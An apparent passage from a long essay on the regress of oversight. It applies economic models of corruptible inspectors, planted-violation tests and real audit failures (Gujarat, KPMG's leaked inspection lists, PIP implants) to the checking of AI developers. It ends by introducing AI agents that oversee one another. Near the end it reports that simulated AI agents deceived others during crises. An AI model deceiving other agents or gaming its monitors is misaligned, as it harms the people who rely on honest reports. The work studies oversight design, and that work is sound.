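If all three are true, every overseer needs an overseer other than itself. The chain leading up from Tarnbrook must then go on forever, return to a body already in it, or end with a body that nobody oversees.

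An endless chain would satisfy the premises, but Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, drily remarks that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". Each of the other ways out has to give something up:

| Way out | Example | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at someone whose power needs no check | Voters | That anyone with power needs an overseer |
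| Stop at someone who can only report | A journalist | That overseeing is always a power |
| Stop at someone who can be trusted | An honest judge | That nobody oversees themselves adequately |
| Turn back in a circle | Three guards who watch one another in turn | That nobody can oversee themselves even through others |

The circle is compatible with the premises as worded, since each guard is watched by another. It is ruled out only if the third premise also forbids indirect self-oversight. In a circle of three, A watches B, B watches C, and C watches A. Each guard therefore oversees its own watcher's watcher, and could use that position to protect itself.

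The premises also apply more strongly in some cases than in others. A traffic warden and an office that can take an AI model off the market both hold power, but the warden's mistakes do much less harm. If each overseer in a chain has less power to abuse than the body it checks, the need for another overseer shrinks at every step and may eventually be too small to justify adding one.

### How many layers are worth having

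It follows logically that a finite chain of overseers ends with one that nobody checks, unless the chain loops back on itself. How long the chain should be is a practical question that depends on the burden another layer would add and the problems it would catch.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure will cost 1,000 unless some layer of oversight catches it. Each layer costs 20 and misses the failure with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With *n* layers, the expected loss from the failure is 1,000 × 0.2ⁿ.

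| Layers | Expected loss | Saved by the last layer | Cost of all layers | Loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 220 |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 60 | 68 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 80 | 81.6 |

The fourth layer saves 6.4 but costs 20, so it isn't worth adding. Higher stakes justify more layers, but not many more. If the failure would cost a million, the government should stop after seven layers.

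Nobody checks the third layer in this example, and the failure still gets through 0.8 percent of the time. The government accepts that risk because removing it would cost more. The example overstates how well oversight works, because real layers may all miss a failure for the same reason, as captured overseers do. It also assumes that a layer works equally well whether or not anyone is watching it. People who worry about the regress doubt this, since an inspector whom nobody checks may stop looking or take bribes to keep quiet.

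### A chain of corruptible inspectors

An inspector who takes a bribe may have to bribe another inspector who catches him. *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* (Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, 1992) builds a model around this possibility, which earlier models of bribery had left out. A simplified version shows how the model works.

Suppose everyone in the chain is willing to take a bribe. Breaking the rule and taking a bribe each carry a fine of 100. An inspector who catches someone can offer to stay silent, and the two split the gain equally. Each bribe-taker has a 50% chance of being caught by the next inspector up.

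If an inspector with nobody above him catches Tarnbrook, they settle on a bribe of 50. Now add a second inspector, just as corrupt. The first inspector has an even chance of having to pay him 50, an expected cost of 25. That leaves 75 to share, so Tarnbrook and the first inspector each gain 37.5, and the bribe rises to 62.5. A third inspector raises it to about 65.6. For an endless chain, with fine *F* and probability *p* of catching each bribe-taker, the bribe is:

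*F* / (2 − *p*)

Here that is about 66.7. An infinite series of crooks therefore has a finite but useful effect, and most of it comes from the first two. Tarnbrook never pays the full fine, but breaking the rule costs it more than it would with a single crook.

The legislature can also raise the fine. If it were 120, Tarnbrook would pay the endless chain 80, enough to deter any violation worth less than that. *Corruption* (Mishra 2004), a survey by one of the model's authors, also concludes that the prospect of paying a bribe can itself discourage offenders. If the law caps fines, the government may have to reward honest reports instead. In the example, a lone inspector needs a reward of 100 to refuse the bribe, but only 75 if a second inspector, even a corrupt one, might catch him.

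However, an inspector who earns a commission on fines has a reason to accuse innocent companies, and Mishra warns that it may be impossible to prevent both kinds of corruption. The simplified version also assumes that inspectors can find violations without effort.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, reaches a much bleaker result by assuming that investigation takes effort and that monitors can make false accusations. Each monitor can investigate the one below, do nothing, or accuse him without investigating. A new monitor checks any accusation. Neighbours in the chain can always make a deal with each other.

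A monitor's reward for exposing a culprit must be at least as large as the punishment the culprit wants to avoid, or the culprit can bribe him to stay silent. But a large reward tempts him to make up accusations, so he must fear a large punishment from the next monitor, who then needs a still larger reward. Strulovici proves that rewards would eventually have to grow by at least a fixed percentage at every link. Nobody can pay unlimited rewards, so at some link the reward is too small to keep a monitor honest. The monitor below him then has no honest check to fear and stops investigating honestly too, and the same happens at each link down to the first monitor. Strulovici concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited.

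The two models are compatible because a chain of overseers has a different purpose in each. Corrupt inspectors can make violations expensive by taking bribes, even if they never tell the truth about what they find. That may be enough to reduce pollution, but a defendant in Wisconsin needs to know whether the court tool is biased, and he can't learn that from a bribe paid in secret.

Strulovici's result also depends on monitors having no ethical motives and on investigations sometimes failing to detect guilt. A monitor who would work honestly whatever the pay could stop the failure from spreading to those below him. Strulovici takes the result as evidence of how much institutions need such people.

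### Hurwicz's answer to Juvenal

Leonid Hurwicz disputed some economists' claim that a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, enforces itself. He replied that this claim considers only legal moves. In what he called the true game, people can also cheat, and enforcement succeeds only if cheating is less attractive than obeying. For example, publishing an honest report might be the best legal choice for Tarnbrook's testing firm, while forging one would pay better.

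He then described several ways a finite number of guardians can be enough. Some rules need no human guard, as when a car park exit slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, have the power to stop misconduct and the ethics to want to. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, provided watching produces honest behaviour.

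Even selfish officials may end the regress if they have more to gain from exposing corruption than from joining it. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced their careers.

Hurwicz relied on what he called "casual empiricism" rather than a proof. His examples refute the claim that the regress always makes enforcement impossible, but a government can't use them to predict when enforcement will succeed. An ambitious official may also advance by burying a scandal. Hurwicz himself cited the prohibition of alcohol as a rule that nobody ever enforced effectively.

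### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives a more precise example. Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for finding a shortfall, he will report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count the money either.

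Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall, and on the other nights only if he reports that the till is correct. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

Suppose counting takes Bob $10 worth of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays him $13.33 for correctly reporting that all is well and $120 for correctly reporting a shortfall. If he counts, he earns an average of $24 a night, or $14 after subtracting his effort. If he always gives the same answer without counting, he averages $12, so counting is his best choice.

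American airport security does something similar by superimposing images of bombs on inspectors' screens. A government could likewise hide a flaw in a copy of Tarnbrook's court tool and pay the testing firm only if it found the flaw.

Rahman also addresses a regress in his own argument, in which a monitor might find a shortcut, then a shortcut to that shortcut, and so on. But if a shortcut is statistically indistinguishable from proper monitoring whatever the worker does, it must catch the worker's misconduct just as well. Only detectable shortcuts do harm, and the contract can punish those. If people have finitely many choices, the series of shortcuts ends.

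The method has several weaknesses:

- **Large payments.** If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay Bob $1,200 for a correct report of a shortfall. Rarer tests need larger rewards.
- **Leaks.** Rahman concedes that the contract fails if the worker tells the monitor about the test. Tarnbrook would probably have to help plant the flaw in its own tool, and could tip off the firm.
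- **Real violations.** In the model, the worker misbehaves only when told to. If a waiter stole from the till on a night when Ann had taken nothing, Bob would lose his pay for reporting it. Ann would need another way to reward him for finding real thefts.
- **Trust in Ann.** The model assumes that she keeps her side of the contract and can't lie about whether she took money.

Planted violations therefore shorten the chain of overseers, but someone still has to run the tests honestly. The tests let a busy or unskilled overseer check a skilled one, which is useful when few officials can test an AI model themselves.

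### A final overseer

In Tarnbrook's case, the chain could run from the testing firm to the clearinghouse, then to a court, and finally to the voters, who elect Wisconsin's Supreme Court justices. The usual argument for stopping there is that voters bear the consequences of their own decisions and so need no overseer.

But voters see very little of what officials do. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2023) describes how much time and skill it takes to follow officials' work, and how each voter can leave that task to others. Few people in Wisconsin would choose a justice for her views on risk scores. Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, adds that small circles of advisers now make most of the biggest decisions, which makes a vote a weaker tool than it once was.

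Giving voters more information doesn't always help. If they can see what a politician does but not whether it works, he may choose a popular measure he knows is useless. For example, a minister might ban a notorious chatbot and neglect the dull work of testing other models.

Hurwicz would reply that voters needn't watch all the time. If they remove one corrupt official, the next has a selfish reason to behave. This is convincing for scandals that many people notice and dislike, but much less so for harm to a small or unpopular group. People serving a felony sentence can't vote in Wisconsin, so many of the people who bear the consequences of the court tool's scores have no say over the officials who allow its use.

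Courts fill part of this gap, because one person can bring a case without persuading a majority. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court set conditions on COMPAS without being able to verify how the software worked. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1953 that his court was infallible only because it was final. A final overseer gives people a decision they can act on, but they still need a way to correct that decision later, such as a new law or a constitutional amendment.

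### A circle of mutual checks

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, thinks it is a mistake to arrange overseers in a hierarchy, because if the one at the top is corrupt, the only remedy is to put another above it. He would arrange them in a circle in which each can check all the others.

His main example is restorative justice, in which an offender, the victim and others affected by a crime meet to decide how to repair the harm. A prosecutor can check the participants if they abuse their power. A court, the media or a human rights group can check the prosecutor, and so can the participants in another such meeting, by complaining to an ombudsman.

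The danger in Hurwicz's circle of three guards is collusion. Strulovici objects that each guard indirectly controls his own monitor. A guard who discovers misconduct may stay silent because an accusation would come back around the circle to him.

Braithwaite's circle is harder to corrupt than a simple ring because each guardian has more watchers. Suppose there are five guardians, and each independently keeps quiet about a colleague's misconduct half the time. In a ring, each guardian has one watcher, so misconduct goes unreported half the time. If all five watch one another, each has four watchers, and misconduct goes unreported only one time in 16. This works only if the guardians are separate from one another. Braithwaite acknowledges that people who deliberate face to face can fall into groupthink, so he also wants outside checks.

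He reports some evidence for this mix from Declan Roche's study of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries. Roche concluded that the people in the meetings did more of the practical work of accountability than the prosecutors and courts above them. The participants were more likely to prevent outcomes that were too harsh, while the outside authorities were more likely to prevent ones that were too lenient, which is a good reason to combine them. But in these meetings a mother can object on the spot that the police have treated her son unfairly, whereas a meeting between an AI company and its regulators seldom includes anyone the company has harmed.

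A dense circle also needs enough independent bodies. Braithwaite (2005) notes that developing countries mostly have fewer campaign groups and weaker regulators to do the checking. If the members disagree about who is at fault, they may also need someone to decide, and that person would resemble a final overseer.

### Outsiders who raise the alarm

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can supervise government agencies. It can look for misconduct itself ("police patrols") or rely on complaints from people affected by an agency's decisions ("fire alarms"). Fire alarms take Congress much less effort, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better from the start. So Congress may be in control of agencies even when it seems to be doing nothing.

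Alarms reduce the need for each overseer to have another, because people who can only complain have little power to abuse. A defendant's lawyer or a university researcher could report a flaw in Tarnbrook's tool without anyone having to oversee them.

But Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise alarms have a stake in the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible. They may also complain only about errors that hurt them. Cameron and Gordon compare them to students, who protest an unexpectedly low grade but never a high one. People may complain if Tarnbrook's tool wrongly labels them dangerous, but they won't if it wrongly labels them safe. Frequent complaints about trivial matters can also lead an overseer to ignore a serious one.

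The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins answered that an overseer can still learn from biased sources. According to Bawn, a report is credible in their model if the source has given up something of value to make it, would suffer for lying, or is known to want the same outcome as the overseer. Bawn adds that legislators usually know what the main interest groups want, which should help them discount exaggerated claims. Cameron and Gordon find that a politician's election challengers can give voters very informative alarms, but only if voters can check the claims with almost no effort, because otherwise the politician can call the alarms fake.

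That is a serious limit for AI, because outsiders can't easily prove that Tarnbrook's method is flawed if it is a trade secret. A law that let qualified researchers examine the tool would make their alarms much more useful.

Fear can also silence people. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official who can threaten to punish whoever reports him. If a regulator inspects Tarnbrook only after a complaint, the company can infer from any inspection that somebody has complained. The regulator can protect its sources by also inspecting when nobody has complained.

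Suppose the chance that an employee complains is one in ten. If the regulator inspects 60 percent of the time after a complaint and 30 percent of the time without one, then when it inspects, there is only an 18 percent chance that someone complained. The drawback is that the regulator ignores some true reports and conducts some unnecessary inspections.

People must also be paying attention. Seifter (2018) found that watchdog groups follow American state agencies less closely than federal ones, and that a shrinking state press covers them less. States have written many of America's AI rules, so few people may hear warnings about the officials who enforce them. A warning never ends the chain of oversight by itself, because someone with power has to respond to it.

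### Why conflicting mandates make the regress worse

When two bodies' mandates conflict, an arbiter has to settle the dispute and so gains power over both. By the regress argument, the arbiter then needs an overseer too. The Irish data protection regulator's dispute with its counterparts over Meta, for example, went first to the European Data Protection Board and then to the General Court, which had to rule on the Board's powers.

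If sixty institutions had about 35 overlapping pairs, as in the earlier example, a separate arbiter for each pair would add about 35 bodies, which could then contradict one another. A single arbiter for all the pairs would avoid that, but it would hold so much power that overseeing it would matter more than overseeing any other body.

Overlapping mandates can also weaken existing oversight. Gailmard (2002) shows that when several principals share responsibility for one agency, each may leave the checking to the others. Suppose two ministries would each gain 15 from an audit of the clearinghouse that costs 20. Together they would gain 30, so the audit is worth having, but neither will pay for it alone. In Gailmard's model, this neglect becomes more likely as oversight matters more to the principals and as their auditing tools improve. Under some conditions, better tools leave the principals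 worse off as a group. An agency that answers to two principals can also excuse a failure to one by pointing to the other's demands, which makes it harder for either to judge its conduct.

A legislature can reduce the problem by ranking the mandates in advance. An arbiter who applies a published ranking has less discretion to abuse than one who decides each case from scratch, and outsiders can more easily check whether she followed it. But legislators can't foresee every conflict, and somebody will have to interpret the ranking. Between countries there is often no arbiter, so the chain of overseers is shorter but the conflict remains unresolved.

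## Checking the checkers: what experiments and past failures show

Governments often add a second layer of oversight after a scandal, but they rarely test whether it works. The best test so far involved factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by requiring yearly outside audits of the most polluting plants. These audits supplemented inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff to regulate about 20,000 plants.

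Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

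Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

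1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

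Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulates, the dust and droplets from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it.

Under the old rules, 73 percent of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. If the plants had been aiming to emit just under the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

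Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Better reports probably had the most effect at the dirtiest plants because those plants had more reason to fear the board. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where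 a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where a reading was slightly above it.

### What the experiment leaves open

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, but Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks, and they would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, though, because the bonuses began at the same time for every plant under the new rules.

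Two years is also a short time, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking, as the auditors had with the plants.

The experiment tested a check on private auditors, not on the regulator. A companion study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), looked at the board's own inspections. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection at some plants but required the board to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that inspections the board targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had some idea which plants were worst.

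Randomness is therefore more useful for back-checking auditors than for finding polluters. An inspector looking for polluters should use what she knows about them. A back-check is meant to keep the auditor honest everywhere, so the auditor must not be able to predict where it will happen.

Gujarat later adopted only part of the reform. The board approved the changes in 2012, but because a court had created the audits, a court also had to approve the new rules, which it did in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the officials can choose, and the fees are fixed. But 3ie found that the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. They gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held them back.

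J-PAL describes the tested reforms as part of the board's strategy, which is only partly right if the back-checks are missing. Gujarat now has a combination of reforms that nobody has tested, and the researchers' reasoning suggests it will work less well than the full set.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat model and changed nothing. The national rules that followed in 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. A government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. If the agency monitors them only by reading their reports, it will make the same omission as Gujarat.

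### Village roads in Indonesia

Gujarat's auditors were private firms. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested government auditors in 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit, but Olken told a random group of villages that the state audit agency would certainly audit them.

To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, check local prices and ask workers what they had earned. He then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. In villages told they would certainly be audited, 19.2 percent of the money was missing, compared with 27.7 percent in the others. The exact levels depend on how much sand and gravel builders lose in normal work, which he estimated by building four short test roads.

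Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems such as missing receipts, which seldom prove a crime. They read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and the audits appeared to work best where the village head soon faced re-election. More of the officials' relatives got jobs on the audited roads, so officials may have switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't examine.

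Olken also used his engineers to check the auditors. Both groups filled in the same checklist for each road, and their scores tended to agree, so the auditors had not simply taken bribes for favorable findings. But this was a single round of audits, and Olken warns that villages and auditors who met year after year might learn to make deals. He suggests rotating the auditors.

He also tried oversight by villagers. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but on average it made little difference to how much went missing. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given the forms to people who liked the project.

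Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reexamined this experiment and found that villagers' monitoring did reduce missing money, but only in villages that didn't expect an audit. They argue that people take less part in oversight when they believe professionals are doing it. If a government adds official AI auditors, researchers and journalists might likewise look less closely.

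### The leaked inspection plans

The United States has had a permanent version of the back-check since 2002, when Congress responded to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The PCAOB examines a sample of each large firm's audits, and fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, so it doesn't need the auditors' goodwill. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

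KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential material with him. Over the next two years, KPMG obtained lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. Partners then had staff go back over the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived.

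A leak like this can make a back-check worse than useless. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits a year, 300 of them flawed, and inspectors examine 50. If the firm can't predict which 50 they will choose, the inspectors should find about 15 flawed audits and conclude that the firm has a serious problem. If it knows the list and fixes any flaws in those 50 beforehand, they will find none, although about 285 flawed audits remain.

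The PCAOB learned of the leak only after someone inside KPMG reported it in February 2017. The firm told the regulators and dismissed five partners, including the head of its American audit practice. The SEC replaced the PCAOB's entire board within a year. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to let an outside consultant review its ethics controls. By then the SEC had also found that KPMG auditors were cheating on internal training exams, including some on ethics.

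The PCAOB still inspects audit firms, but its position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's budget rules kept that provision out of the final law. In July the PCAOB's chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and most of a new board.

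The SEC's power over the PCAOB let it clear out a board that had failed to protect its own secrets, and later let a new administration replace a board whose approach it disliked. Making the members harder to remove would prevent the second use but also hinder the first. Congress originally gave them such protection, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2010 because it left the president with too little control.

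### The certified breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide, possibly more. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. It could sell them across the EU because TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified its quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which German authorities had approved as one of the EU's notified bodies.

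TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP usually knew the dates in advance, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. The certifier did not test the implants or check PIP's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

People outside this chain noticed the problem. French surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, and French health inspectors found the industrial silicone at the factory in March 2010. The FDA had visited PIP in 2000 and sent it a warning letter listing serious faults in how it made a different, saline-filled implant. The letter was public, but it didn't lead European authorities to discover the fraud.

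Courts took much longer to decide whether the certifier had done anything wrong. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, though they had to act on signs of trouble. French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland until a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that it had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

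The EU changed both how notified bodies check manufacturers and how national authorities check notified bodies. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. When a national authority assesses a notified body, experts from the Commission and other countries take part, so the body's home government can't judge it alone. Manufacturers must also disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another notified body refused, which makes it harder to look for a more lenient one.

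These rules deal with most of what went wrong at PIP, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The stricter approval process also contributed to a shortage of notified bodies, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates for many older devices. A government that raises standards for AI auditors all at once could expect similar delays.

### Licensed private regulators

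Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators, which governments would license and audit, to address two problems. Legislators can't turn their aims into technical rules quickly enough, and leaving the rules to industry takes decisions about values away from people voters can hold responsible.

Under the proposal, a government might decide that AI hiring tools must not unjustifiably disadvantage protected groups. A private regulator would work out how to achieve this, check its clients and penalise those that broke its rules. A private regulator of banks might require them to let its software sample their transactions automatically. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, and each government would audit whether the regulator's clients met that country's goals.

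The arrangement would let officials supervise a few private regulators instead of thousands of companies. But the companies would choose and pay their regulators, as Gujarat's plants once chose and paid their auditors, so the arrangement depends almost entirely on the government's audits. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model won't suit every situation.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, named capture and collusion as risks and drew two cautionary lessons from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

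They drew more hopeful lessons from private certifiers of medical devices and from the regulation of British lawyers. The PIP case is a good reason to be cautious about the lesson from medical devices. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board supervises the bodies that regulate lawyers. In 2024 it published an independent review that criticised the solicitors' regulator for its handling of Axiom Ince, a law firm that had collapsed with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. This second layer of oversight exposed the regulator's failure, but only after the clients had lost their money.

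Outcomes are harder to measure for AI. A government can compare private regulators fairly soon by counting fraudulent payments or car accidents, but not by counting rare disasters. Suppose two private regulators each oversee ten AI developers for five years. Each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year under the good regulator, and a 1 in 100 chance under the bad one. The good regulator has a 95 percent chance of a spotless record, and the bad one still has a 61 percent chance, although its developers are ten times as dangerous.

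For such risks, the government would have to judge how well a private regulator tests its clients' models, perhaps by repeating some of the tests. It would then need much of the technical skill that the proposal is meant to make unnecessary for it.

### Who accredits AI auditors

Most firms that evaluate the leading AI models need no licence. Formal accreditation exists mainly for a narrower service, certifying companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers and review one another under international agreements, a working example of the circle of mutual checks that Braithwaite favours.

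The certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, not that a particular model is safe. The company also picks and pays the certifier.

In the EU, national authorities approve the notified bodies that will assess some high-risk systems, but these approvals are running late. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. This second arrangement is closer to the Gujarat experiment because the developer doesn't choose its examiner.

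Britain has been more cautious. In 2025 the government said it would convene professional and industry organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for AI auditors, leaving formal accreditation for later. One sensible argument for waiting is that an accreditor needs agreement on what good testing is before it can judge who does it well. Until accreditation exists, clients have to judge the auditors themselves.

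New York City shows what can happen when a law requires AI audits but barely regulates the auditors. Since 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor needs no licence. The city's consumer protection department enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on its enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

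The Comptroller was able to embarrass the department because his staff looked at the companies' websites instead of relying on the department's files. But they mainly checked whether employers had published what the law required. Nobody in this chain routinely repeats a bias audit to check its numbers.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give people with no financial stake a say over how Anthropic balances profit against its public mission. The company described the arrangement in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune summarised it that month in an article on Anthropic's dual-class shares.

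The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have almost no control. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. They lose it once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

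A majority of the board can normally replace a chief executive, so the trustees hold real power. It is less clear who holds power over them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Under that design, the trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague, but no outsider can vote a trustee out.

The trust's powers have no end date, though Anthropic can amend them. In 2023 the company said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which it presented as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards it, the founders would start with half the votes they needed. They would then have a large say in whether the trust survived, even though it is meant to restrain them.

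The ban on holding stock removes the most obvious financial motive for leniency, but the trust has nothing like a back-check. Trustees who want to know whether a new model is safe will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff, as TÜV Rheinland depended on PIP's. They could reduce this dependence by hiring their own evaluators and choosing directors who insist on seeing the results.

### Features that helped

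| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | How problems came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Researchers' back-checks |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Routine back-checks |
| Indonesian roads | The state | The state | Engineers' samples |
| PCAOB and KPMG | Congress | Listed companies and brokers | A report from inside KPMG |
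| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Surgeons, then French inspectors |
| New York hiring audits | The employer or its supplier | The employer or its supplier | The State Comptroller |

Preventing audited companies from choosing and paying their auditors has the best support, since the Gujarat experiment is the only one of these cases that changed both and measured the result. But the experiment also introduced back-checks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those two changes. Independent funding is also not enough. The PCAOB employee who leaked information wanted a job at KPMG, which no rule about the PCAOB's budget could have prevented.

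Random re-checks probably matter just as much, provided the sample stays secret. A regulator can make leaks less valuable by drawing the sample only days before the visit, or by using software to draw it, so that few employees know it in advance.

The PIP fraud came to light because outsiders had access to the evidence. A surgeon holding a ruptured implant could see that something was wrong without anyone's permission. Outsiders can rarely examine an AI model this freely, so legislators would have to create that access, for example by giving qualified researchers a right to test models.

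For Tarnbrook's court tool, a state agency could choose a testing firm from an approved list, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second firm repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. Defendants' experts could examine the tool under a duty of confidentiality. Interpreting the repeat tests would be harder. Two competent firms can get quite different results from the same AI model if they word their questions differently, whereas competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. The agency would therefore first have to learn how much honest testers disagree.

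## Oversight institutions run by AI systems

People did the checking in Gujarat, on Java and at the PIP factory, though sometimes badly. Ruan would hand most of this work to AI agents, which would oversee other agents and one another.

An AI agent today often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result, an arrangement Ruan calls a "Logic Monopoly." Ruan cites evidence that agents without outside checks behave badly. In one simulated economy, 31.4 percent of agents began deceiving others during crises, though nobody had rewarded them for it, and the deceivers got rich much faster than the honest agents.

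### Three branches and 66 institutions

Ruan splits each task among three branches. Suppose Tarnbrook's agents have to settle a trade in several currencies, which is close to Ruan's worked example. The rule-making branch sets the goal and the limits, such as whom the agents may pay. The executive branch prepares the payments inside sealed hardware. The adjudicating branch checks them before any money moves and sends disputes to a judicial body. Software enforces the split through a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite.

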